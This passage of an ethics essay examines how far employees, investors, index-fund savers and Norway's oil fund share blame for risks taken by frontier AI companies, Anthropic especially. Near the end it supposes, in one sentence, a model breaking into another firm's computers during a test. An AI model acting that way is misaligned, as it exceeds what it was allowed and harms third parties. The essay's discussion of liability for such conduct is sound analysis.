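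Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time as Coxon and published an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology site relaying a Business Insider report, he left partly because he was no longer sure that Anthropic made the world better. He praised its research, its altruistic staff and the sacrifices it had made for safety. But he worried that Anthropic has an incentive to think the worst of others, especially OpenAI, because it justifies its work by saying that it can't trust them to lead.

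This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's defence. If Anthropic's staff believe, partly because they need to, that their rivals won't slow down, they should look for evidence outside the company. Zarkesh urged them to do so by talking to people elsewhere in the industry. Coxon had also complained of what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China.

### Excuses for staying

Some people can't afford to resign. A cook whose rent depends on her next pay cheque has a good excuse for staying, and she contributes so little that she doesn't need a very strong one. A researcher with several million dollars doesn't have this excuse. She may have large debts, but if she took them on after she began to doubt the company's conduct, she helped to create her own need. In 2023, 80,000 Hours advised readers to save enough to live on for 6 to 12 months so that they could leave if they had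 to.

A visa can make resigning harder. A foreign worker in the United States on an H-1B visa usually has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another employer to sponsor her, change her immigration status or leave the country. If her children are at school there, having to leave would be a serious hardship. That risk may excuse her for staying in her job while she looks for another, but not for staying for years without looking. A leading researcher is also likely to find a new sponsor more quickly than a bookkeeper.

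Contracts rarely stop employees from leaving, but more often limit what they can say afterwards. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing vested equity. Signatories could not reveal that the agreement existed, according to 80,000 Hours. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left because he had lost confidence in the company, refused to sign. After a public outcry, Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had removed it from its recent exit documents, Engadget reports. Anthropic once used secret agreements of this kind too, but Carlsmith says it has stopped and no longer enforces the old ones.

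An employee who signed an agreement to stay silent in order to protect most of her family's savings is less to blame for her silence, and the executives who imposed the terms are more to blame for what the public didn't hear. But the agreement gave her little excuse for continuing to do dangerous work, because she could have signed it, left and kept her vested shares. She would have lost her unvested stock by resigning, whether or not she spoke, but that loss is a weak excuse for staying if she already had enough to live on.

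## Investors, from founding backers to index funds

When a company takes a wrongful risk, it is harder to say what a shareholder does wrong than what an engineer does wrong. An engineer who doubts the company's conduct has to decide whether to keep working there. A shareholder does no work for the company, and once it is listed she can usually sell her shares in seconds.

### Three grounds for holding investors responsible

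Sandbu (2012), in *Stakeholder Duties*, tests three possible grounds for holding investors responsible for what a company does: they enable it, they benefit from it, or they are complicit in it. He imagines a burglar, just out of jail, who needs money for lock picks and a crowbar. You could lend him the money at interest, or give it to him in return for everything he steals, minus a reasonable salary. Most people would say you share responsibility for the burglaries either way, but the reason may not apply to someone who buys shares on a stock exchange.

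The burglar can't work without your money, but a listed company raises money from so many people that one investor's refusal won't stop it. Most investors also buy on the secondary market, where their money goes to an earlier holder rather than the company. Sandbu rejects the argument that investors enable the company as a group, because it would make people who bought new BP shares decades ago more responsible for its 2010 oil spill than the people who owned BP at the time, which he finds absurd. His objection is weaker for a young AI company, which may spend its new shareholders' money within a year or two.

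He rejects benefit as a ground for culpability because too many people gain from a company's conduct without having anything to do with it. Traders can buy contracts whose value follows a company's share price, although the company is not a party to them. Someone who owns part of a burglar-alarm firm profits when burglaries rise, but nobody thinks she is partly responsible for them.

Suppose, however, that the burglar issues tradable certificates to his backers, and you buy one for a cent from another holder, hoping to sell it for two. You haven't enabled any burglary, and you may never receive any loot. Sandbu thinks there is still something wrong with your investment, because the burglar is now working partly on your behalf. He compares this to a husband who leaves the family's holiday plans to his wife. Whatever she books is his plan too, even before he hears about it. Likewise, the people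 who set up a company authorise its board to use their capital on their behalf, and anyone who later buys their shares takes their place. Creditors, by contrast, only have a contract with the company. He concludes that shareholders are complicit in a company's wrongs, while creditors generally are not, or are much less so.

Some investors fall between lenders and shareholders. Anthropic borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. A lender who plans to convert is more like a shareholder than a bank. The Tech Portal reports that a paper charge on the notes accounts for most of the company's $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026.

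Sandbu deliberately leaves open whether "responsible" means culpable or only obliged to help repair the harm, so his argument does not show that shareholders are to blame. He also allows two excuses. Most shareholders don't know what their companies are doing, though they often should, and most can do very little about it. A shareholder with neither excuse may have to sell her shares, or use her votes against the wrongdoing even if that costs her money.

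### Backing a company or playing the market

Sandbu's argument depends on the idea that a company acts for its shareholders. Smith (2014), in *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?*, doubts that most shareholders have any project in common with the company. Many own shares only through a fund. Others buy to spread their risk, bet on a trend such as an ageing population, or exploit a pattern in prices. Someone who holds Anthropic shares for two hours, for example, is hardly helping to build Claude. Smith suggests that fewer than a quarter of investors may evaluate a company's plans at all.

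Smith thinks that all these people knowingly take part only in the stock market, which rewards profits whether or not a company earned them honestly. They therefore answer for any gains that came from wrongdoing, but not for what a particular company does. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, shareholders who had profited from the banks' misconduct would have owed taxpayers compensation for the bailouts, up to the amount of their gains. This is close to the beneficiary pays principle, and it would give shareholders remedial responsibility without blame.

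Smith's account is convincing for people who bought the market as a whole, but less so for an investor who read Anthropic's prospectus, compared the company with OpenAI and bought the shares because she wanted Anthropic to win. By Smith's own test, she is in the minority who evaluate a company's plans. A venture capitalist who interviews the founders before investing is an even clearer case. Sandbu's account fits both investors better.

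What investors should know also depends on how they invest. Spurgin (2001), in *Do Shareholders Have Obligations to Stakeholders?*, describes a man who thinks pornography is wrong but buys shares in a publisher without looking into it, and learns years later that it sells a pornographic magazine. An investor who picks his own companies and helps direct them can't plead ignorance, just as a driver who never services his car can't plead ignorance when the brakes fail. But Spurgin excuses shareholders from detecting harms that only experts could see, especially in industries that use frontier science. An Anthropic shareholder therefore doesn't need to evaluate the company's alignment research herself, but she should know that its staff disagree about the danger.

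The philosopher Avery Kolers takes a stricter view in a 2001 article on ethical investing. He defines investment so broadly that few people with savings can avoid it, and he thinks investors share responsibility for what companies do with their money. He first concludes that investors should withdraw, but then allows that shareholders may sometimes stay if they use their position to push companies towards moral goals. Someone who holds AI shares could use this defence only if shareholders have some influence over the company.

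### Where the money goes

Sandbu is right that most share purchases give a company no money, but frontier AI companies raise unusually large amounts of new money. In Anthropic's offering of about 980 million shares, each of the seven co-founders sold 3,378,378, according to Financial Express, or about 24 million in all. If no other holder sold, the remaining 956 million shares were new, and the company received nearly 98% of what buyers paid, about $79 billion before fees. Each founder received about $280 million. Smith points out that many companies now list mainly so that their founders can cash out, but that was not the main purpose here.

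Six large technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately, The Tech Portal reports. Anthropic already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months.

Someone who bought 100 shares in the offering gave Anthropic $8,300, most of which will probably pay for computing. If she had refused, nothing would have changed, because demand was strong enough for the company to raise both the price and the number of shares. Small investors mattered more as a group, since the company set aside up to 20 percent of the shares for them, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). If they took the full amount, they supplied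 about $16 billion, or nearly a quarter of what Anthropic must pay over the following year.

A person who bought the same shares a day later paid another investor rather than the company. Her purchase can still help the company slightly by supporting the share price. When its shares are worth more, a company can offer new employees fewer of them and raise more from its next issue. It can also use its shares to buy other companies, the one shareholder contribution that Smith takes seriously. The investors who bought $6.6 billion of OpenAI shares from its staff in 2025 paid the employees, but the sale also helped OpenAI by showing other staff that their own shares could be worth real money.

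Refusing to invest is most likely to make a difference when a company is just starting. Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million before the company had a product. If the lead investor had withdrawn, the founders would have had to find someone else, perhaps on worse terms or after a delay.

### What happens when shareholders sell

When an investor sells shares, another investor buys them, so the sale doesn't take money out of the company. It can affect the company only through the share price. If many people refuse to own AI shares, the remaining investors have to hold more of them than they would otherwise choose, which they will do only for a higher expected return. That means a lower price today, so the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

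Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated the size of this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). A simplified version of their model gives:

*Rise in required return = P × T × (1 − c²) × D ÷ (1 − D)*

P is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, and T is the proportion of the market that some investors avoid. c is the correlation between the avoided shares and the rest, and D is the proportion of investors' money held by those who avoid these shares. The correlation matters because, if AI shares rise and fall with the rest of the market, owning more of them adds little risk.

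Suppose P is 6 percent, AI companies make up 5 percent of the market, and the correlation is 0.8. The table's last column applies the result to all $895.4 billion of Anthropic's commitments, which exaggerates the effect because the company can pay for much of this from revenue.

| Share of investors' money that avoids AI companies | Rise in required return | Extra cost to Anthropic per year |
|---|---|---|
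| 10 percent | 0.012 percentage points | About $110 million |
| 50 percent | 0.11 percentage points | About $970 million |
| 90 percent | 0.97 percentage points | About $8.7 billion |

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the first of these costs would barely affect it. Berk and van Binsbergen reached a similar conclusion about ethical investing as a whole. They estimated that ethical investing had changed companies' cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and that ethical investors would need to hold more than 80 percent of all investable wealth to change it by one percentage point. They advise such investors to keep their shares and vote them.

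The model assumes a large market with many willing buyers, so it doesn't apply to a start-up with three possible backers. It also leaves out publicity. A well-known fund that sells its shares and explains why may persuade customers, recruits or legislators to take the complaint seriously, even if the share price doesn't move.

Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare selling shares with voting them in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, companies can avoid harming other people at some cost to profits, and some investors care a little about those people. Suppose a safety measure would cost Anthropic $10 billion and cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million, which is worth $80 billion at $10 million a life. A saver with $500 of shares in a company worth $1.1 trillion would lose about $4.50 if the company's value fell by the full cost. She would need to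 care only slightly about other people to vote for the measure. But if she sells her shares in protest, someone who cares less may buy them and vote against it.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales find that voting leads companies to the best outcome if most investors are even slightly altruistic. Selling shares achieves this only if everyone is considerably more altruistic. If most investors are completely selfish, selling does more good than voting, but usually not enough to reach the best outcome. These findings assume that shareholders can decide such questions by majority vote.

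### Votes that can't change anything

Public investors in Anthropic cannot outvote its founders. They hold Class A shares, which together carry 49.9 percent of the votes on general matters, Financial Express reports. The seven co-founders control a single special share that carries the other 50.1 percent, and any four of them can decide how to vote it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder also has about 1.6 percent of the votes through ordinary shares, which brings their combined total to about 61 percent. The company warned that buyers of Class A shares could not swing a vote "regardless of how they vote". A trust with no financial interest in the company elects four of the seven directors. Strategic partners may receive shares with no general voting rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

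Shareholders have little power at Anthropic's rivals either. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin together do at Alphabet. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints its board. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Straits Times article based on Reuters reporting, cites Meta as a warning. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle child-safety concerns.

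Shareholders can still try to persuade the founders or the trustees, and a fund manager with billions invested will probably get a meeting. Shareholders may also be able to sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' profits against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. In Delaware, where it is registered, anyone with at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can ask a court to enforce that duty. Outsiders whom the company endangers have no such right, and judges seldom overrule directors who considered the matter honestly.

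Founder control might make the company safer. The founders could pay for an expensive precaution that ordinary shareholders would reject, and Anthropic told investors that it might give up profitable opportunities for its mission. But in the earlier example, such a decision would cost a founder with about $20 billion of shares about $180 million, while the saver would lose a few dollars at most. Small savers could therefore most easily afford to vote for caution, but they have the least power to do so.

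This arrangement gives public shareholders a good excuse for failing to change the company, but a weaker one for having bought the shares. Someone who invests knowing that she can never overrule the founders hands over more authority than an ordinary shareholder does. She also can't easily use Kolers's defence, because she has too little influence to justify keeping her shares. But if she chose Anthropic because she trusted its founders more than their rivals, she can give that as her reason, and others can judge whether her trust was reasonable.

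### Tallinn's attempt to displace careless money

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had more influence than any of these shareholders, because he led Anthropic's first funding round. He also knew more about the danger than most. In 2020 he estimated a one-in-six chance that humanity would not survive the century, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. He had already helped found two organisations that study such threats.

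CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, citing Forbes, reports that he put about $60 million into Anthropic and that his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the offer price. That is 260 times what he paid, less than the 345 times in the estimate that Financial Express relayed. He doesn't seem to have been after the money. People familiar with the investment told CNBC that he had not expected it to be profitable, according to NDTV Profit.

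In *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (Semafor, 2023), Tallinn said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He had thought that worried people could steer AI companies towards safety by funding them, but by then he believed this had failed. His own Future of Life Institute had organised a call for a six-month pause in AI research, which Anthropic and other companies he had funded did not sign. He complained that people at the companies were privately concerned but publicly avoided acting on it. He still considered Anthropic the most careful company, and noted that it had delayed releasing Claude for safety reasons.

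Tallinn later defended his investment in an online discussion. He said that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, probably from venture capitalists, so his refusal would not have slowed AI development much. But he accepted that the criticism was fair if he thought of himself as choosing a policy for everyone in his position. A dozen worried investors who all give this excuse can launch a company, even if no single one of them makes a difference.

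Tallinn's main critic replied that Tallinn and the other early backer, Dustin Moskovitz, probably did make a difference. If people concerned about AI safety had refused to support another company, the founders might have struggled to find money and staff. The critic also said that others could take an investment as an endorsement, and that an investor may find it harder to criticise the company later. Another participant had declined to invest in Anthropic for similar reasons, including the fear that owning shares would bias his judgement. Tallinn admitted that the question of endorsement had made him hesitate, but a world in which he had declined didn't seem obviously better to him.

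Tallinn's two defences work against each other. If venture capitalists were ready to invest, he displaced investors who didn't care about safety, but that made the company safer only if he then influenced it, and he says he influenced it too little. If nobody else was ready to invest, he helped create a new competitor in a race that he thought might kill everyone. According to CzechCrunch, he told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's focus on safety was good but that the company also spread the technology.

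If Tallinn has no influence over the company, the best remaining argument for his investment is that the profits go to him rather than to someone else. A venture capitalist might have kept the $15.6 billion, but Tallinn says his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safer. A fund that distributes much of his giving increased its grants from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Those grants are tiny compared with his stake, most of which he can't yet sell. The good his investment does will therefore depend mainly on what he does with the stake once he can sell it.

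### Holding AI shares as a hedge

Tallinn also argues that his donations matter most if AI advances quickly, which is when AI shares are likely to make him richest. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran analysed this idea in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). In her model, a charitable foundation tries to counter a harmful activity. When the activity grows, the companies behind it profit more and each donated dollar can do more good. The foundation may therefore do best by owning more of those companies' shares than an ordinary investor would, a strategy known as mission hedging.

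Suppose a donor has $100 million and thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. An ordinary fund would grow to $110 million in either case. AI shares would grow to $180 million if progress is fast and shrink to $40 million if it is slow, which also averages $110 million. If each million does three units of good when progress is fast and one when it is slow, the ordinary fund would do 220 units of good on average and the AI shares would do 290.

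The second and third rows of the table show how easily the result can change.

| Assumption | Ordinary fund | AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| A million dollars does three units of good if progress is fast | 220 | 290 |
| Progress is so fast that most of the money arrives too late, and a million does half a unit | 82.5 | 65 |
| As in the first row, but a rival wins and the donor's AI shares fall to $60 million | 220 | 110 |

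The scenario in the second row is a serious possibility. Tallinn says his policy works badly if powerful AI arrives very soon, because he can't sell shares in private companies quickly enough. If AI kills everyone, the profits will be useless unless he has already spent them.

Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for charitable purposes, built a more detailed model in 2022. He concluded that investments of this kind should eventually make up only about 5 to 20 percent of an altruistic portfolio, measured by risk, and that an extra dollar was better put into ordinary investments at the time. A large bet on a few shares adds a lot of risk, and their prices follow the danger only loosely. People who give money to AI safety are also likely to have much of their wealth in technology already, so an Anthropic employee who keeps all her shares as a hedge is adding to a bet that many other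 donors have made.

Even when the hedge works, the donor has to subtract any harm that her investment does. That harm is probably close to zero if she buys existing shares, but it could cancel the benefit if she buys new ones. In the example, the AI shares do 70 more units of good than the ordinary fund, so buying new shares makes sense only if the extra money for the company does less than 70 units of harm.

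On Sandbu's account, a donor who owns Anthropic shares is complicit in what the company does, whatever she intends to do with the profits, because the company acts on her behalf. She could avoid this by making a contract with a bank that pays her when Anthropic's share price rises. But the bank would probably buy Anthropic shares to cover its risk, so her money would have much the same effect. Delegation seems too formal a test if it condemns her in one case and clears her in the other. Whether she has committed to giving the money away seems more important, because if she hasn't, she is simply betting on AI.

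### Savers who own a little of everything

Most people who profit from AI shares made no such bet. If Anthropic makes up 1 percent of an index fund, a saver with $50,000 in the fund owns $500 worth of Anthropic shares, or about six at the offer price. If an index adds Anthropic, the funds that track it will be among the buyers as staff and early backers become free to sell, so some of the founders' and employees' wealth will eventually come from other people's pensions.

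Spurgin thinks such savers should research the fund they choose but not every company in it, so their ignorance is usually not culpable. Even a saver who knows about the holding has no vote, because the fund is the legal shareholder. Smith's account fits her case well. She may have to give up a gain of a few dollars if it came from wrongdoing, but she hasn't joined in building anything.

Pension trustees have less of an excuse than the savers they choose for, because they decide which funds to offer and can pay someone to read a prospectus. Some large managers also let clients choose how to vote their shares. *The Moral Responsibility of Shareholders* (Ingierd and Syse, 2011) gives special attention to institutional investors of this kind. Norway's government pension fund, usually called the oil fund, has probably thought harder about investor responsibility than any other institution.

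### Norway's oil fund

Norway's oil fund invests the country's petroleum income and was worth about $2.3 trillion in October 2026. In 2003 a government commission led by the lawyer Hans Petter Graver proposed ethical guidelines for the fund, which took effect the following year. The commission thought an investor could be complicit in a company's gross wrongdoing even with a small stake. It gave three reasons: the fund invests in order to profit from the company, owning the shares creates a lasting connection with it, and the fund is free to invest elsewhere. None of these reasons depends on whether selling the shares would change the company's behaviour.

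The commission also suggested that complicity might depend on "whether the investment is in equity or bonds", as Sandbu reports, but Norwegian policymakers decided to treat the two alike. Under the guidelines, the fund was to avoid investments that carried an unacceptable risk of contributing to serious wrongs, such as gross violations of human rights or severe environmental damage, so a company's likely future conduct mattered as well as its past conduct. An independent council on ethics investigated companies and recommended which ones to exclude, and the central bank usually followed its advice.

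In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because Israel was using the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The American government protested, and in November Norway's parliament suspended ethical divestment while a new commission reviewed the rules. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, made up 16 percent of the fund's shares. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, defended the pause by arguing that if the rules forced the fund to sell those shares, it would no longer be a broad global index fund (HotNews.ro, *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei, care suspendă regulile de investiții etice*).

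According to Investor.bg's *Норвегия замразява етичните съображения за инвестиции на инвестиционния си фонд*, he worried that technology companies' links to the war in Gaza would force the fund to sell. His concern was not AI safety, but the same argument would apply if the council ever decided that a frontier AI company was endangering the public. MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* reports that by October 2026 the fund had made no ethical divestments since the pause began, and ten companies made up more than 20 percent of its shares.

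On 15 October 2026, the new commission recommended letting the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's NATO allies (Fouche and Wagner, 2026, *Norwegen erwägt Ende des Investment-Banns für Rüstungskonzerne*). The council on ethics would only supply analysis, while the central bank would decide whether to sell and whether to publish its reasons. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross objected that investing in such weapons signals to the world that they are acceptable. Withholding the reasons for a sale would make divestment less effective, since an unexplained sale puts little pressure on the company.

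Stoltenberg's argument shows that excluding the largest companies would be expensive, but it doesn't show that owning them is blameless. On the Graver commission's reasoning, a larger holding makes the problem worse, because more of the fund's income depends on the company's conduct. The argument does challenge the commission's third reason, since a fund that has promised to own the whole market is less free to leave out the largest companies, but Norway made that promise to itself and can change it.

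The fund is worth about $400,000 for each Norwegian and pays for a quarter of public spending, so Norwegians benefit from its AI shares whether they want to or not, and none of them can sell a personal portion. But unlike Anthropic's public shareholders, Norwegian voters control the institution that invests for them. The government plans to present its proposals in spring 2027, and parliament will probably vote on them in the middle of that year, according to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*.

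## How blame is graded and what those who profit owe

Suppose a capabilities researcher helps build a model that her company should not have trained, and nothing goes wrong. She will seem much less blameworthy than she would after a catastrophe, although she did the same work.

### Whether a good outcome reduces blame

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel gave this problem its modern form in two 1976 papers, both called "Moral Luck". Williams imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and Williams thinks something would be wrong with him if he didn't. In Nagel's version, the driver has neglected his brakes, and his negligence kills a child only if one runs into the road, which he can't control. Most people think it unfair to blame anyone for what they can't control, but most also blame the negligent driver far more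 if he kills a child. Nagel thought we could not simply give up either belief.

Many philosophers deny that outcomes affect how much a person is to blame. Michael Zimmerman, in "Taking Luck Seriously" (2002), compares two gunmen, one of whom fails only because a bird flies into the path of his bullet. The gunman who succeeds is to blame for more things, including a death, but Zimmerman denies that he is more to blame. Norvin Richards argued in 1986 that outcomes mainly affect what other people can tell about a person, as when a crash reveals bad brakes that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

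Those who think results matter to blame can point out that most legal systems punish murder more severely than attempted murder. The psychologist Fiery Cushman found in 2008 that people judged whether an act was wrong mainly by what the person believed and wanted, but gave more weight to the harm when deciding how much to blame or punish. This finding doesn't show that people are right to judge this way, and anger on behalf of a visible victim might explain it.

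The view that results matter fits extinction especially badly, because extinction would leave nobody to do the blaming. If full blame required the disaster, nobody could ever hold the gamblers fully to account. Survival is also weak evidence of how large the gamble was. Suppose we think it equally likely that the researcher's model carried a 10 percent chance of disaster or a 0.1 percent chance. If no disaster comes, the probability that the risk was 10 percent falls only from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

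Outcomes affect what a person owes more than how much blame they deserve. Susan Wolf, in "The Moral of Moral Luck" (2001), agrees that equally careless drivers deserve equal blame, but thinks the one who killed a child should accept a special tie to what he did. Likewise, if two researchers remove the same safety test for their models and fraudsters use one of the models to empty bank accounts, the researchers are equally to blame, but only the one whose model was used owes the victims repayment.

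### Five people compared

If luck doesn't affect blame, we can grade people by what they did and knew at the time. The table compares five people. The capabilities researcher holds the average Anthropic stake of about $44 million, the safety researcher turned down her equity, and the support worker is a canteen cook who earns a wage. The buyer paid $8,300 for new shares after reading the prospectus, and the saver holds $500 of the same stock through an index fund.

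| Person | Contribution | Knowledge | Freedom to refuse | Benefit | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researcher | Large | Detailed | High | $44 million and a salary | Some, over her own project |
| Safety researcher | Helps releases but may lower the risk | Detailed | High | A salary | Some, if managers act on her tests |
| Cook | Tiny | Has heard the warnings | Low, if her rent depends on the job | A wage | None |
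| Buyer of new shares | About a ten-millionth of the new money | Has read the warning | Complete | Any rise in the shares | Almost none |
| Saver | Almost none | May not know of the holding | Limited by her pension scheme | A few dollars | None |

If the company is wrong to take the risk, the main theories of complicity and culpability rank these people differently.

| What the theory looks at | Ranked highest | Ranked lowest |
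|---|---|---|
| Contribution (Lepora and Goodin) | Capabilities researcher | Saver |
| Joining in (Kutz) | Both researchers and probably the cook | Saver |
| Difference made to the risk | Capabilities researcher | Safety researcher, if her work lowers the risk |
| Owning shares (Sandbu) | Capabilities researcher, buyer and saver | Safety researcher and cook |
| Awareness of the risk | Both researchers | Saver |

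The capabilities researcher is the most blameworthy, or tied for most blameworthy, under every theory of complicity. She might still have a justification, but she can't escape blame by choosing a different theory.

How much blame the safety researcher deserves varies most between accounts. On Kutz's account, she is in the same position as the capabilities researcher, because she knowingly does her part in the same project. If only the difference she makes counts, she might deserve praise. As in the dispute between Karnofsky and Ellen, whether she deserves blame or praise should depend on whether managers act on her results. Turning down equity gives her less reason to deceive herself, but it doesn't make her tests more useful.

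Under Sandbu's account, the saver is complicit and the cook is not, while Kutz's account probably implies the reverse. Neither result should count for much, since the saver can decide almost nothing and the cook's work has hardly anything to do with the risk. The buyer is more to blame than either because, although her money made almost no difference, she knew about the danger and could have kept her $8,300 without loss.

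### Stopping comes before paying

The chemical plant owner's first duty is to stop endangering people, and building the town a clinic while leaving the corroding tank in place does not fulfill it. The capabilities researcher's first duty is likewise to stop doing the work that makes the gamble worse, by changing jobs within the company or leaving it. The cook, who adds so little to the risk, may have no such duty.

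People who can change what the company does also have a duty to use their influence. This duty grows with control, so it falls most heavily on founders and senior managers. A research lead can refuse to sign off on a release, while the buyer can do little more than write to the directors.

An AI researcher who donates might reply that she can offset the extinction risk her work adds instead of stopping the work. John Broome argues in *Climate Matters* (2012) that people who fully offset their carbon emissions do no injustice by emitting. The argument might work even better for extinction risk, because the risk she adds and the risk her money removes would fall on the same people. If her work adds one in ten million to the chance of extinction and her donations remove as much, nobody is in more danger. However, she can't measure either amount, whereas an emitter can count tonnes of carbon.

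An employee who stops this work may still owe what she gained from it. Disgorgement means giving up a gain that came from wrongdoing, and the law sometimes requires it even if nobody can show a matching loss. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), the House of Lords let the British government take the royalties that the double agent George Blake was due from his autobiography. Blake had broken his promise to keep official secrets, but the book had caused the government no loss it could claim as damages. An employee could similarly owe her gains from a reckless gamble that hurt nobody. American law puts more weight on who receives the money. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court held that when the securities regulator makes wrongdoers give up net profits, the money should generally go to their victims.

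Compensation is a separate duty, since victims may have lost far more than anyone gained. The capabilities researcher might owe them more than $44 million if she culpably helped cause the harm. The saver would owe at most the few dollars she gained, and the cook would probably owe nothing, because she earned an ordinary wage for ordinary work.

### Whether donated shares settle the debt

Many people at Anthropic intend to give much of their wealth away. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the seven co-founders had pledged 80 percent of their wealth. At the time, Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. At the IPO's offer price, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. After giving that away, each founder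 would have about $4 billion left.

Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts. Staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and the company gives three shares for each one pledged, Mint reports. Staff hired later can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one. About half of the employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

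An early employee with $44 million of vested shares could therefore pledge $22 million, and the company would add $66 million. Charities would get $88 million, but she would give up only a quarter of that. The rest would come from Anthropic's other shareholders, including savers, each of whom would own a slightly smaller part of the company.

The match also makes it harder to judge the safety researcher who turned down her equity. If she joined early enough that her shares would now be worth $10 million, she could have sent $20 million to charity and kept $5 million. She sent charity nothing by refusing them, but she had no fortune at stake when she reported a bad test result. Refusing makes more sense for someone whose judgement can stop a release than for someone with no part in such decisions.

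In October, Anthropic committed another 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, a company Anthropic will own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund may receive another 2 percent, at the board's discretion, each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a baseline. Together with the founders' pledge and the staff match, about 20 percent of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes.

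Whether other people can use such schemes depends on their company. In May 2025, OpenAI's staff couldn't donate their equity because they needed the company's permission to transfer it, according to CNBC's *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity*. When OpenAI arranged a sale, they could still sell their equity and donate the cash, though they might lose part of it to tax.

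A donor who gives away everything she gained from a wrong no longer profits from it. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their early stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, KSL reports. An employee who gives away half of her gains still profits from the other half. But giving up a gain doesn't by itself repair the wrong. If the plant's owner gave the money he saved on the tank to an opera house, he would no longer profit from his gamble, but the town would still have received nothing from him.

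The likely recipients of AI wealth include charities for global health, extreme poverty and wild animals. One co-founder plans to donate to a savings programme for American children, according to the US Treasury secretary. These causes may do more good than any other use of the money. AI endangers the people they help, since extinction would include everybody. But a donor chooses them because they are poor or young, and would have the same reason to help them if AI were safe. Such gifts are generosity, or perhaps a duty of all rich people, rather than amends for the risk.

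Funding AI safety research comes closer to repair, because everyone exposed to the risk gains if the research works. But the donor still decides what would make them safer without asking them. Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, recommended that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. Whatever his motives, that would let people decide what to do with the money. Anthropic says its fund may make direct payments to specific groups.

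The sums are small compared with the risks that critics fear. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 20 percent of Anthropic is worth $300 billion, or $37.50 for each of 8 billion people. At the regulators' figure of about $10 million per life, $37.50 would compensate each person for about a four-in-a-million chance of death. Compensating everyone for a 1 percent chance would take $100,000 each, or $800 trillion in total, more than the wealth of all the world's households. Even fair compensation would not amount to consent, because nobody could have refused the offer.

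### Making those who profit bear the costs

People harmed by AI can't rely on donations if donors choose how much to give and to whom, but the law can force a company to pay. In "The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability" (1997), the legal philosopher Gregory Keating argues that fairness requires those who gain from imposing a risk to bear the cost of the accidents that result. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents it still causes, so it keeps the profits of a dangerous activity while the people injured bear the losses. If the company has to pay for those accidents, it can spread the cost among the people who gain from the activity, through higher prices and lower dividends.

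One of his main examples is *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn turned some valves on the dock's wall. The ship slid off its supports and damaged the dock. Nobody had ordered this or could have predicted it in detail, but the court made the government pay because such accidents are characteristic of running a ship with a crew. By the same reasoning, if a model breaks into another firm's computers during a test, its developer should pay even if the testers were careful, because unexpected behaviour is characteristic of developing AI.

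Enterprise liability creates a duty to remedy harm even if no one is culpable. It is easier to apply than a theory of blame because a court needn't decide what each engineer believed. But it also raises the question of who belongs to the enterprise. If AI cures diseases, patients benefit too, so a company could argue that taxpayers should share the cost. This argument is stronger for benefits people already enjoy than for those the company has only promised.

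Enterprise liability can't make a company pay more than it has. If the damages exceed that, limited liability protects the shareholders' other wealth, and the victims bear the remaining cost.

### A $10 trillion accident

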